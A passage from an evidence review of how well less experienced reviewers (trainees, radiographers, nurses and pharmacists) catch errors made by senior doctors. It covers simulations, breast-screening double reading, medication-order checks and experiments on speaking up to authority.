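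An experiment of the same design with 31 dialysis nurses seems at first to contradict the doctors' results. Nurses with at least ten years in the speciality made 90 of a possible 192 detections (47%), and those with less made 48 of 180 (27%). The gap was similar for procedural errors (45% against 23%) and for errors that took specialist knowledge to detect (50% against 32%), although Patel and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant. Experience probably helped with both types, so the nurses' results give no reason to think that less experienced staff match veterans on procedural errors.

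Some doctors lacked the knowledge they needed. Five of those who missed the unexplored blood didn't know which part of the abdomen "zone 1" meant. But attention mattered too, as it did for developers who hadn't thought about security. The same group later simulated a ward round in a virtual world, tested doctors' knowledge separately, and warned them before their second case that it might contain errors. Many of the doctors then found nearly all the errors they knew enough to recognise.

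The surgical experiment partly fits this report's question because its reviewers varied in expertise and the researchers knew what they had planted. But no trainee was checking a senior doctor's work. The instructions asked for comments on "the resident's evaluation", so reviewers had reason to think a trainee had managed the patients. The researchers also didn't report a false alarm rate for either group.

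### Catching errors on the ward

Patel and colleagues also describe a small study in which an observer shadowed a senior doctor, a trainee and a medical student for a total of ten hours in an intensive care unit for heart and chest patients. The senior doctor detected 18 errors and corrected 15, the trainee detected 13 and corrected 8, and the student detected 8 and corrected 2. Most of the senior doctor's detections required expert knowledge, while the few errors the student corrected were mostly routine.

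There was only one person at each rank, so differences between them could reflect temperament, their patients or how busy they were, as well as expertise. Two equally good doctors who each catch about 15 errors on average in a period like this would differ by five or more roughly four times in ten. The observer also couldn't know how many errors each person came across. Many of the errors the senior doctor corrected were the doctor's own, so the count doesn't measure how well they checked other people's work. And a student may see what is wrong with an order but have no authority to change it, which could explain much of the gap in corrections.

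Doctors in intensive care mostly make decisions in groups, and a group might find more errors than its members would alone. To test this, the researchers had a senior doctor read two new cases aloud to five teams during their morning rounds. The 32 participants were nearly all trainees, from first-year doctors to fellows, who have finished general training and are specialising further. On average, the teams found 4.8 of the eight planted errors, or 60%.

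That is far more than the 23% that the surgeons and surgical trainees found on average when reading alone, but the cases were different and the doctors came from another speciality. More people would also find more errors even without discussion. If six people each find 23% of the errors and their misses are independent, they will find 79% between them. Teams that discussed the cases more did find more errors (r = 0.8), but there were only five teams, and finding errors may have led to more discussion.

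The discussions also produced 16 new errors. Team members challenged ten of them, and the teams corrected nine. Across the five teams, the doctors caught 24 of 40 planted errors and left seven new ones uncorrected. One case involved a diabetic emergency in which the patient needs insulin, which lowers the potassium in the blood, sometimes dangerously. The planted error was too small a dose of potassium. In one team, a trainee said that the patient needed no extra potassium because insulin would make the level rise. Nobody objected, so the team replaced an inadequate dose with none. In another team, a trainee mistakenly recalled a transfusion of five units of blood that the case had never mentioned, and the team did not correct the mistake.

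Slightly over half of the new errors were slips, such as mixing up two test results, and the rest came from wrong knowledge or interpretation. In one instance a first-year doctor spotted a new error, but two trainees senior to that doctor ignored the correction. The researchers sensibly conclude that such discussions need an expert's supervision, but all the teams consisted mainly of trainees, and the study didn't test whether an expert would have prevented the errors.

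On real rounds, a senior doctor takes part in the discussion. In the ward-round study mentioned earlier, Patel and colleagues recorded three rounds covering 34 patients and counted 237 errors, of which the teams corrected 153. Ten to thirteen people took part in each round, but the senior doctor made just over half of all corrections. Trainees above their first year made 17%.

The teams left 33 of the senior doctors' 74 errors unresolved (45%), compared with 21 of the trainees' 75 (28%). Only the errors of nurses, pharmacists and other staff were more likely to go unresolved than the senior doctors'. This would fit with juniors hesitating to correct a senior doctor, but the researchers defined error very broadly. About three quarters of all the errors were "information loss", which included forgetting to bring a test result and leaving a question unanswered. Some of the unresolved errors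 were doubts that nobody in the room could have settled, such as a senior doctor saying they were not sure that a patient's kidneys were recovering.

### Radiographers reading breast screening images

England's breast screening programme provides a much larger comparison. Two people read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They need only these images and any from her earlier screenings. The programme has used radiographers as readers since the 1990s because it has too few radiologists.

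In *Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms*, Chen, James and colleagues (2023) analysed a year of routine work by 401 readers, covering 1.4 million examinations. The figures are for the first reading of each set of images, before another reader's opinion could affect the result.

| First readers | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | Women recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
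|---|---|---|---|
| 224 radiologists | 7.84 | 5.0% | 17.1% |
| 177 radiographers | 7.53 | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| Both professions, over 10 years' experience | 7.75 | 4.8% | 17.5% |
| Both professions, 5 years or less | 7.71 | 5.8% | 14.9% |

None of the differences between the professions was statistically significant. Radiographers found 4% fewer cancers, and a rough calculation from the p-value (0.08) suggests that the true difference is between zero and 8% fewer. This difference is small, though it matters in a programme that screens two million women a year. Radiographers chose to recall about 44 healthy women per 1,000, and radiologists about 42.

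Experience affected false alarms more than profession did. The newer readers found as many cancers as the veterans but recalled about ten more healthy women per 1,000. A comparison that counted only the cancers found would not have shown this difference.

The study doesn't give detection rates as this report defines them, because it doesn't count the cancers that both readers missed. The two professions also read different women's images, though this probably matters little with so many women.

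Radiographers' misses also overlap only partly with radiologists', and the study includes an example in each direction. RSNA's *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage* shows images in which a radiographer missed specks of calcium that a radiologist flagged, and the woman had a high-grade early cancer. Allegretto (2022), in *Could radiographers help with double reading of mammography?*, shows a 3 mm cancer that a radiologist missed and a radiographer caught. *The influence of breast density and key demographics of radiographers* cites research in which a radiologist with a radiographer as second reader found 9% more cancers than a radiologist alone. Hofvind, Geller and Skaane (2008), in *Arbitration Cancers in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening Program*, measured a similar gain of at least 10% when two people read independently and settled disagreements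 by consensus.

### How the programme settles disagreements

A second reader also adds false alarms, so English centres use a further step, called arbitration, when the two readers disagree. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1.1 million women in a trial at 46 centres. A third reader made the decision at 13 centres, and a group of two or more made it at the other 33. Some centres also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall.

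The first readers in the study wanted to recall 58,863 women, of whom 8,783 turned out to have cancer. After the second reading and arbitration, the centres recalled 45,768 women and found 9,656 cancers. That is 10% more cancers found and about 28% fewer healthy women recalled than with the first reader alone. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of arbitration, because if arbiters overruled a first reader who had correctly spotted a cancer, nobody did the tests that would have revealed it.

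In the earlier formula for when checking makes work worse, false alarms did harm because the expert gave in to them. Here a new judge, with no earlier decision to defend, sees the images and both opinions before anyone acts on them. Rereading the images takes little time, far less than a third team would need to reconsider a surgical patient's whole treatment.

*Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* reports that some British units pair two radiographers and ask a radiologist to read only the images they disagree about. The English comparison doesn't show that this is safe, because it counted what individual first readers found, and its researchers called for more work on reading without radiologists. Two radiographers may make the same errors, which a radiologist would have caught.

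### Training, volume and feedback

Radiographers may do so well because they aren't less expert at this task. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes their training as typically reaching master's level. Like the radiologists, they must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. They take the same regular tests, in which every reader judges a set of 60 women's images. Biopsies after recall also show them whether a suspicion was right. A surgical trainee, by contrast, may wait years to see a second patient with a missed ureter injury, and may never learn what happened to the first.

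It is hard to tell which of these matters most, because the programme requires all of them of every reader. No group of radiographers read only 500 images a year or skipped the tests. Readers with five years' experience or less found no fewer cancers than the others, which is some evidence that practice on the job isn't essential for finding them. They may have learned enough in training and their first few years, and then gone on learning which harmless shadows to ignore. Allegretto mentions that studies from before digital mammography suggested that radiographers raised more false alarms than radiologists, which would also fit if ignoring harmless shadows takes longer to learn. But those studies may differ from the new one in training, equipment and much else.

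Dutch figures also suggest that radiographers and radiologists differ less in relevant experience than their job titles imply. At the two screening units in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, radiographers had been reading screening mammograms for 69 months on average and radiologists for 79. The radiologists had far more medical training, but much of it was probably irrelevant to reading screening mammograms.

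How narrow the task is may matter as much as the preparation. A reader always answers the same question, whether to recall this woman, so she never has to work out what kind of error to look for. Programmes also choose which radiographers to train, and those who can't reach the standard presumably don't become readers.

We also can't be sure that the gap between ranks is smaller in screening than in surgery. Trainees found 15% fewer planted errors than senior surgeons, and radiographers found 4% fewer cancers than radiologists, but the surgical estimate is too imprecise to compare the two. Screening and surgery differ more clearly in how much reviewers missed overall. In Dutch research that Cooper and colleagues cite, two readers together found about 80% of cancers, while the surgeons and trainees, reading alone and without a warning, found about a quarter of the planted errors. Even this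 comparison is rough, because cancers on mammograms may be easier or harder to spot than planted errors in written cases.

### Reading independently or checking a known verdict

First readers have to form their own opinion, but second readers may be able to see what the first reader decided, which changes their task from finding cancer to judging whether a colleague was right. In the 43 centres with usable data, Cooper and colleagues found that the computer system hid the first reader's decision for only 34% of women.

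When the first reader had recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader also recalled her about 75% of the time if they could see this decision and 70% if they couldn't. When the first reader had found nothing, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either way. So knowing that a colleague had recalled a woman made second readers more likely to recall her, but knowing that a colleague had found nothing had no noticeable effect. Perhaps readers feel more open to blame when they dismiss a correct warning than when they raise a false one.

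The effect matters because two readers who agree on a recall usually bypass arbitration. If the second merely goes along with the first, a false alarm skips the step most likely to stop it. Centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 4.16% when they could, with no significant difference in cancers found. First readers, whom nobody could have influenced, also recalled fewer women where the system hid their decisions, so some of this gap reflects differences between centres. But the pattern was similar within the six centres that used both arrangements.

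Influence between readers may also lead them to miss more cancers when there is no arbitration. Cooper and colleagues cite research on a Dutch programme without arbitration, in which readers found 83% of cancers when they read independently but 76% when the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Independent reading also led to more biopsies of harmless lumps. Whether to hide the first reader's decision therefore depends partly on what happens when the readers disagree.

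Less experienced readers seem to be influenced most by a colleague's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose to see the first reader's opinion and name. Pairs agreed more often when the more experienced reader went first than when that reader went second. The order shouldn't have mattered if both had read independently. The researchers couldn't tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion, but the most likely explanation is that they deferred to more experienced colleagues.

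de Vries and colleagues found no sign that pairs who agreed more had worse results, and suggest that newly qualified readers could learn from seeing an experienced colleague's decision. As evidence that deference is harmless, though, this is weak. The 81 pairs of readers found 712 cancers between them, about nine per pair, so the study could easily have missed a substantial effect on the number found. It also didn't count cancers that came to light between screenings, which are the ones a deferential second reader would have helped to miss.

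## Nurses and pharmacists checking doctors' medication orders

In breast screening, both readers do the same job, but a hospital drug order passes through several professions with different jobs. The nurse or pharmacist who receives an order usually knows less than the doctor about why the patient needs the drug, though a pharmacist may well know more about the drug itself.

### From the doctor's order to the patient

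*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) studied drug errors in 11 units of two Boston teaching hospitals over six months in 1993. Doctors there usually wrote medication orders by hand. A unit secretary without medical training copied each order onto the medication sheet, and a nurse checked the copy. The pharmacy dispensed the drug and sent it to the ward, where a nurse gave it to the patient. Nurses therefore had two chances to stop a wrong order, when checking the copy and at the bedside, and pharmacists had one, before the drug left the pharmacy.

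Research nurses visited each unit at least daily, asked staff about drug injuries and near misses, and read every patient's record. Investigators then interviewed the people involved. They found 334 errors, counting only those that had injured a patient or could have done so.

| Step | Errors | Stopped before reaching the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 (48%) |
| Copying and checking the copy | 40 | 13 (33%) |
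| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Giving the drug | 126 | 2 (2%) |

Nurses stopped 55 of the 63 wrong orders and pharmacists stopped the other eight. Across all four steps, nurses made 86% of the interceptions and pharmacists 12%.

The 48% figure is high, given that an interception includes getting the order changed, but the true rate could be higher or lower. Leape and colleagues point out that if a nurse questioned an order over the telephone and the doctor corrected it before the nurse wrote it down, the error was not recorded. The research nurses also collected their reports on the wards, so they may have heard less about what pharmacists stopped in the pharmacy. Counting errors that nobody noticed would lower the rate.

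Pharmacists also sometimes lacked the test results and clinical details that would have shown them an order was wrong. After the study, both hospitals set out to bring pharmacists onto the wards and into doctors' rounds.

### What nurses do to intercept errors

The Boston figures don't show what the nurses did to catch so many errors. Flynn, Liang and colleagues (2012), in *Nurses’ Practice Environments, Error Interception Practices, and Inpatient Medication Errors*, asked 686 nurses on 82 medical and surgical units in 14 New Jersey hospitals how often they did four things, which the researchers had drawn from earlier interviews with nurses:

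- comparing the list of drugs to be given with the patient's record at the start of a shift
- working out the reason for each drug
- asking doctors to rewrite orders that contained improper abbreviations
- making sure that patients and families knew the drugs well enough to question a change

Nurses rated each practice from 1 (never) to 5 (all of the time), for a possible total of 4 to 20. The units' averages ranged from 14.0 to 18.7. Each additional point was associated with 0.19 fewer medication errors per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient's stay for one day), or about 13% of the average rate of 1.42. Given the standard error of 0.08, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.35. Nursing hours per patient were not significantly associated with either the practices or the errors.

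This was a correlation between units during one period, and nobody assigned any unit to check more. Capable managers and good relations between nurses and doctors may increase checking and separately reduce errors. Nurses reported more interception practices where they rated their working environment as more supportive. Units whose patients have simpler needs may also have fewer errors and more time to check. Nurses who say they always compare the records may not always do so.

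The error counts are a bigger problem, because they came from incident reports. Flynn and colleagues cite an estimate that the average American hospital patient is subject to at least one medication error a day, or 1,000 per 1,000 patient-days. That estimate uses a broader definition, but even if only a tenth of those errors reached patients, incident reports would have captured about 1.4% of them. Small differences in how readily units file reports could create the whole association, or hide a much larger one.

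### The last step and the second nurse

Two or three people handle a doctor's wrong order before the patient receives anything, but a nurse who draws the wrong amount into a syringe at the bedside may inject it within seconds. Most nurses in the Boston hospitals worked alone most of the time, so usually only the patient was there to notice the mistake. This is presumably why Flynn and colleagues counted teaching patients about their drugs as an interception practice.

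The 2% in the table partly reflects how the researchers counted. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they recorded an error in ordering, another in dispensing and a third in giving the drug, because the pharmacist and the nurse had each had a chance to stop it. Some of the 126 errors in giving the drug were therefore failures to catch a doctor's error, and by definition nobody intercepted them. In some of these cases, the nurse may have doubted the order but carried it out.

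Many hospitals try to add the missing check by having a second nurse verify the drug before the first one gives it. This practice shows what happens when a check becomes routine, but it doesn't test less expert review, because the second nurse is usually a colleague with similar training.

In a study published in 2021, Westbrook's research group in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of the doses independently, each going through the steps without hearing the other's answers. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that this happened about 1% of the time. For 93% of these doses, the nurses shared information as they went. Comparing the observers' records with the patients' charts showed 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses.

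The comparison group had only 231 doses with a missing or incomplete check, and after adjustment the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher odds of an error. Nurses may also have skipped the check when a dose was easy. When policy let nurses decide whether to double-check a drug, the doses they double-checked had fewer errors than the others (29 per 100, against 37), perhaps because nurses asked for help when they had a specific doubt.

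The Sydney study also can't show whether nurses catch doctors' mistakes, because it counted departures from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. If a doctor ordered the wrong drug and the nurse gave it as ordered, the dose could count as correct.

### Checking independently or together

Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, read the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. They found that 63% called for independent checks, as ISMP does, but only 26% explained further how to do the check or why independence matters. A medication safety officer told them that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?"

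*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation in children's units, describes shared checks as largely a way to get the two required signatures. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. That is reasonable, but it means an error missed at the first check may be missed at all the later ones.

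A 2026 randomised trial by Westbrook's group tested whether a second nurse's check helps when it is done independently. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs.

| Nurses | Errors detected when one nurse checked | Errors detected with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
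| All | 66% | 78% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63% | 83% |
| Less than five years | 73% | 67% |

If two average nurses missed errors independently, they would together catch about 89%. Pairs actually caught 78%, and the newer nurses gained nothing from the second check, probably because people try less hard when they share a task. Newer nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook, who wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks, writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs. That must refer to each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together found more.

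The newer nurses also did better than the experienced ones when each checked alone, a difference Westbrook describes as significant. So experience doesn't always make someone a better checker, even when they work alone. Perhaps recently trained nurses still follow every step deliberately, while experienced nurses rely on habit.

Independent checks helped in a simulation, where nurses had time and knew that researchers were studying them, while shared checks made no measurable difference on busy wards. No trial here compared the two kinds of check directly, so the setting may explain some of the contrast. Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks weren't feasible on their wards.

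Earlier trials are no more conclusive. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested emergency and intensive care nurses on a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to ISMP, pairs of nurses always noticed the wrong vial, while single nurses noticed it 54% of the time. But 67% of the pairs and 91% of the single nurses missed an error in a weight-based dose. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 review, identified 13 studies and found too little good evidence to say that double checks reduce errors.

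A check can also miss an error in the item it covers. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs were still correctable when the nurses reached the double check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that contained the error and passed it.

### Which errors need only a rule

A chemotherapy simulation, which ISMP cites for its results on mistaken identity, gives the clearest comparison between types of error. Ten nurses checked drug pumps that a colleague had set up. They used an old checklist for half the pumps and a new one for the rest. They caught 80–90% of the pump programming errors, which involved comparing two sets of numbers, but only about half of the mismatches between the drug label and the doctor's order. For those mismatches, both checklists included a step to compare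 the label with the order but didn't specify which details to compare.

The old checklist had no item for comparing the patient's wristband with the label, and nurses using it caught 3 of 20 wrong-patient errors. With the new checklist, which had such an item, they caught 16 of 20. This is a much larger effect than the developers' checklists had, perhaps because the item specified an exact physical comparison. The new checklist also included an instruction to stop and consider whether the order made sense, given everything the nurse knew, but this made no difference. Nurses had 30 chances to catch a clinically unsuitable order and caught none.

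The table compares these results with those from other studies. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) tested nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors in a simulated room with planted hazards. Ashcroft, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, recorded what pharmacists found in routine checks at 20 British hospitals.

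| Error | What a checker needs | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | The usual range; sometimes the patient's weight or a kidney test | Boston staff stopped 35 of 50 wrong-dose orders (70%) |
| Known allergy | The allergy record, and which drugs are related | Boston nurses stopped about 10 of 15 such orders; 55% of participants caught the allergy in the opioid simulation |
| Duplicate drug | The full list of current drugs, and which names mean the same kind of drug | British pharmacists found 605; nobody knows how many they missed |
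| Wrong patient | The wristband and the label | 15% caught without a specific checklist item, 80% with one |
| Wrong choice of treatment | The diagnosis and the patient's condition | None of 30 caught in the chemotherapy simulation |

Only the last row always requires the diagnosis. A nurse with the right documents and a reference table can often catch the others.

The Boston figures are consistent with this. If we subtract the wrong doses and allergies, staff stopped only about 18 of the other 65 wrong orders (28%). In 25 of those 65, the largest group, the reviewers disagreed with the doctor's choice of treatment. Leape and colleagues don't say how many of those 25 orders the staff stopped, so other types of error may partly explain the low rate. But a poor choice of treatment may be harder to spot than an allergy, since allergies are written somewhere in the record and the order itself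 may look normal.

In the opioid simulation, doctors were more likely to spot the documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more diligent about expiry dates. Such differences help a pair only if both people check, but participants completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check.

### Pharmacists checking junior and senior doctors

The British pharmacists reviewed 124,260 orders over seven days and found errors in 10,986 of them, or 8.8%. The most common error by far, 28% of the total, was leaving out a drug the patient needed on admission. Often the patient already took the drug at home, so a pharmacist can find the omission by comparing the patient's usual medicines with the new chart. Doses that were too low or too high made up another 19%, and many other errors were missing details in the order, such as the strength or signature.

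Only 5% of the errors pharmacists reported were in selecting a drug, and more than half of those were drugs prescribed by accident. In Boston, where doctors helped to judge the cases, wrong choices alone made up 19% of ordering errors. The two studies used different definitions, and the Boston study counted only potentially harmful errors, but the gap suggests that pharmacists seldom report a drug that is plausible but wrong for the patient, either because they can't see the problem from the chart or because they regard the choice as the doctor's.

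Doctors in their first two years after medical school wrote 68% of the orders, and consultants wrote less than 3%. Pharmacists found errors in 4.8% of consultants' orders, compared with 8.6% for first-year doctors and 10.2% for second-year doctors. The errors they found in senior doctors' orders were no less severe on average than those in junior doctors' orders. Pharmacists may hesitate to call a consultant's order an error, and this kind of data can't rule out that this explains part of the difference in rates.

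It also isn't a detection rate. Nobody rechecked the orders that pharmacists had passed, so we don't know how many errors remained.

### Unfounded queries and delays

Figures on unfounded queries are much harder to find than figures on errors caught. Ashcroft and colleagues had panels of doctors and pharmacists verify each reported error, which makes their count of 10,986 errors more trustworthy. But because the count includes only confirmed errors, it can't show how often pharmacists questioned a correct order. The Boston researchers also started from errors, so their data wouldn't include a nurse who phoned about a correct dose and accepted the doctor's explanation.

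Even a very low false alarm rate could produce many needless queries. Leape and colleagues estimate that patients in their study received 700,000 doses. If, for illustration, staff had questioned one sound dose in a thousand, they would have made about 700 needless queries, nearly eight for every error intercepted. Most would probably take only a few minutes, because the doctor can explain the reason or look up the dose.

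The risk is greater when the checker applies a rule to a patient who is an exception. Someone who has taken morphine for months may need a dose that would be dangerous for anyone else. A nurse who knows only the usual range will object, and a tired junior doctor covering for a colleague may cut the dose and leave the patient in pain. British pharmacists may also amend or clarify some parts of an order themselves, so they can make a mistaken correction without having to persuade a doctor first. It is unclear how often either happens. The Sydney observation and the simulations of double checks measured drug errors and planted errors, not changes to correct orders.

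The evidence on how much time checks take is better. In the Sydney hospital, each double check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital, excluding time spent looking for a colleague. Halligan and colleagues cite research in which waiting for a check harmed patients by delaying critical medicines. A justified query can also cause a delay. One of the Boston errors was an order that the pharmacy filled late because staff couldn't reach the doctor to verify it.

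Removing a routine check may therefore do little harm. Westbrook reports that an American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital among 4,417 children followed over 40 months. In those double checks, a second nurse repeated the first one's work. The result is no reason to drop the checks that nurses and pharmacists make on doctors' orders, which stopped nearly half of the harmful orders found in Boston.

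## Whether nurses and trainees speak up when a senior doctor is wrong

The Boston counts don't show how many of the wrong orders that reached patients the nurses overlooked, and how many they noticed but carried out without speaking up. Other researchers have tried to separate the two by giving staff an instruction that is plainly wrong, so that ignorance alone can't explain why someone follows it.

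### An overdose ordered by telephone

The best-known of these experiments took place in a psychiatric hospital in the 1960s. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a member of Charles Hofling's research team telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. He called himself Dr Smith, a name none of them knew, and told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The maximum dose on the label was 10 mg a day. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on a telephone order. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before the patient received one.

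All but one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 nurses and nursing students at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse.

About half of the 21 nurses who went ahead said in interviews afterwards that they hadn't noticed the overdose, although the experiment is usually cited as evidence of obedience. The others had noticed and assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. So probably about a dozen nurses saw the problem, including the one who refused, and nearly all of them went ahead. The interviews may overstate how many nurses missed the overdose, because it's easier to admit to missing a label than to ignoring it.

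In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with three changes. The caller used the name of a doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they were free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose.

Any of the changes could have caused most of the drop from 95% to 11%. Nurses who handle Valium regularly can recognise an excessive dose without reading the label, so more of them probably noticed the error. They also had better grounds for trusting their own judgement than Hofling's nurses, who had never heard of Astroten. A colleague could confirm the doubt or share the blame for refusing. The effect of a familiar doctor's name is less clear, since it might make the order more believable or make it easier to ring the doctor back. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, attributes the drop to the chance to discuss the order with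 others, but the experiment changed three things at once and had 18 nurses, so it can't show that.

The later result also fits better with ordinary hospital work, where Boston staff stopped 70% of the wrong-dose orders that researchers found. Hofling's experiment probably shows what happens when a nurse can't judge the drug, can't check the caller and has nobody to ask.

### A transfusion the patient had refused

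Later experiments put trainees in a simulated emergency with an actor playing the senior doctor. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, recruited 49 trainee anaesthetists at two Canadian universities and told them the exercise was about teamwork. Each trainee joined an operating team of actors playing two nurses, a surgeon and a senior anaesthetist. The researchers introduced the senior anaesthetist as a new member of staff the trainee could expect to work with soon. The patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused blood transfusions. During the crisis, the senior anaesthetist told the trainee to give blood anyway.

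Most trainees checked the blood and gave it, although they knew the patient had refused it. To recognise the error, they only had to remember what the patient had said, which took no medical expertise.

The researchers also scored how strongly each trainee objected, using a scale that has since become common. The table shows the version in *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (Violato, Stefura and colleagues, 2024). It is based on the scale that *Gender, power and leadership* (Pattni, Bould and Hayter, 2017) used for respiratory therapists (staff who look after patients' breathing) working with a male or female anaesthetist. In the examples, a doctor keeps trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient's oxygen level falls.

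| Score | What the junior person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says nothing | |
| 2 | Hints at the problem | Reads out the oxygen level |
| 3 | Asks about the plan or suggests a backup | Asks whether the doctor would like to give oxygen first |
| 4 | Asks or suggests repeatedly and starts a discussion | Says the level is very low and proposes taking the tube out |
| 5 | States the concern clearly and directly | Says "I am uncomfortable with this" and calls it a safety issue |
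| 6 | Takes over, or goes past the doctor for help | Blocks the next attempt |

The score measures how forceful an objection is, not how well it works. A tactful question might persuade a reasonable senior doctor faster than a confrontation would.

In Sydor and colleagues' experiment, final-year trainees typically made effective challenges. Second-year trainees typically asked a single question, or stated a concern and didn't pursue it. The least experienced trainees made the weakest challenges, even though everyone knew enough to see the error. If a hospital relies on its most junior staff to check senior doctors, more of the errors those staff notice may therefore go uncorrected, in addition to the errors they miss.

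### Strict and friendly seniors

Sydor and colleagues also randomly assigned each trainee to a team whose actors followed either a hierarchical script or a more equal one. The typical strength of the trainees' challenges was the same in both groups.

*Power and conflict* (2015) tested the effect of the senior doctor's manner more directly. In a simulated breathing emergency, 34 trainees had four opportunities to challenge clearly wrong decisions by an actor who was either strict and dismissive or open and inclusive. The median best score was 3.0 with the strict senior and 3.5 with the open one, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Nobody with the open senior scored below 2.5, while scores with the strict senior went as low as 1.0, so at least one trainee said nothing at any of the four opportunities.

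Another simulation points more clearly towards an effect of hierarchy. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 emergency teams a wrong drug order for a child. Half of the teams followed it, and they were more likely to do so when the actor behaved more hierarchically. But the researchers didn't assign this behaviour at random, and an actor may well become more domineering with a team that doesn't resist.

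These results can be reconciled if a friendly manner helps a little. The two randomised experiments were too small to rule out a small effect, and they tested only a few minutes of friendliness from a stranger. Trainees may need months of evidence that a particular senior doctor welcomes objections. Still, a friendly manner was far from enough. Even with the open senior, the typical trainee's strongest objection in *Power and conflict* fell somewhere between asking about the plan and repeatedly suggesting another.

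### Hinting instead of objecting

A score of 2 or 3 means the person did say something. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) describes what this looks like among 40 respiratory therapy students and 19 paramedic students, who each had to assist an actor playing a senior doctor. The doctor repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin as its oxygen level fell. He had instructions to brush off questions and suggestions and, when a facilitator prompted him through an earpiece, to say that what happened was ultimately his responsibility.

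According to the researchers, who watched the recordings, all of the students realised the patient was in danger. Only 38 of the 59 (64%) challenged the doctor directly, for instance by telling him to stop. The other 21 made four suggestions or asked four questions on average, and read out the oxygen level five times. One said "I think that's a little low" when the level had fallen to 74%, which is dangerously low.

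The students who did challenge the doctor averaged only three suggestions or questions and three readings, but a challenge usually ended the exercise sooner. Both groups made such remarks at about the same rate, between four and five a minute. Unlike the others, the challengers changed their approach when the doctor ignored them.

For half of the students, an actor played the patient's distressed sister. Respiratory therapy students challenged the doctor more often when she was there (17 of 20) than when she wasn't (6 of 20), which is the largest effect in any of the randomised simulations. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they included the sister as a distraction. She was a poor test of distraction, though, because her script had her question both the doctor and the student. She may have acted as an ally, or reminded students that someone would hold them to account. Paramedic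 students mostly challenged the doctor with or without her there (15 of 19 overall), perhaps because paramedics learn to act without a doctor present.

### When participants know that the senior is acting

In the transfusion and breathing-tube experiments, the researchers hid their real purpose from participants. Violato and colleagues dropped the data of one paramedic student who had guessed that the exercise was about challenging authority. People who know that the senior is an actor have little to lose by objecting, and they may work out that the researchers want them to object.

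A simulation in which everyone knows that the senior doctor is playing a part may make staff look more outspoken than they are. It tests whether they can put an objection into words, but is weaker evidence of whether they would raise it with a colleague who could take offence. Trainers who use such exercises to assess staff may therefore overestimate how readily they speak up.

Even deceived participants know that the patient is a mannequin, which could bias the results either way. People might object more forcefully if a real patient were at risk, but they also have more to lose from a quarrel with a real supervisor. Most of the trainees in the transfusion experiment said afterwards that they would have behaved the same way in a real operating theatre.

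### Reasons for silence

The Canadian researchers interviewed 44 of the trainees who had been through the transfusion scenario. Many had learned to avoid conflict with senior doctors, who would be supervising them again. Some phrased objections as questions so they wouldn't seem to be challenging anyone. One trainee's father, an anaesthetist, had advised going along with whatever the senior doctor wanted. The researchers had the impression that the strongest challengers thought more about the patient, while the weakest thought about the consequences for themselves.

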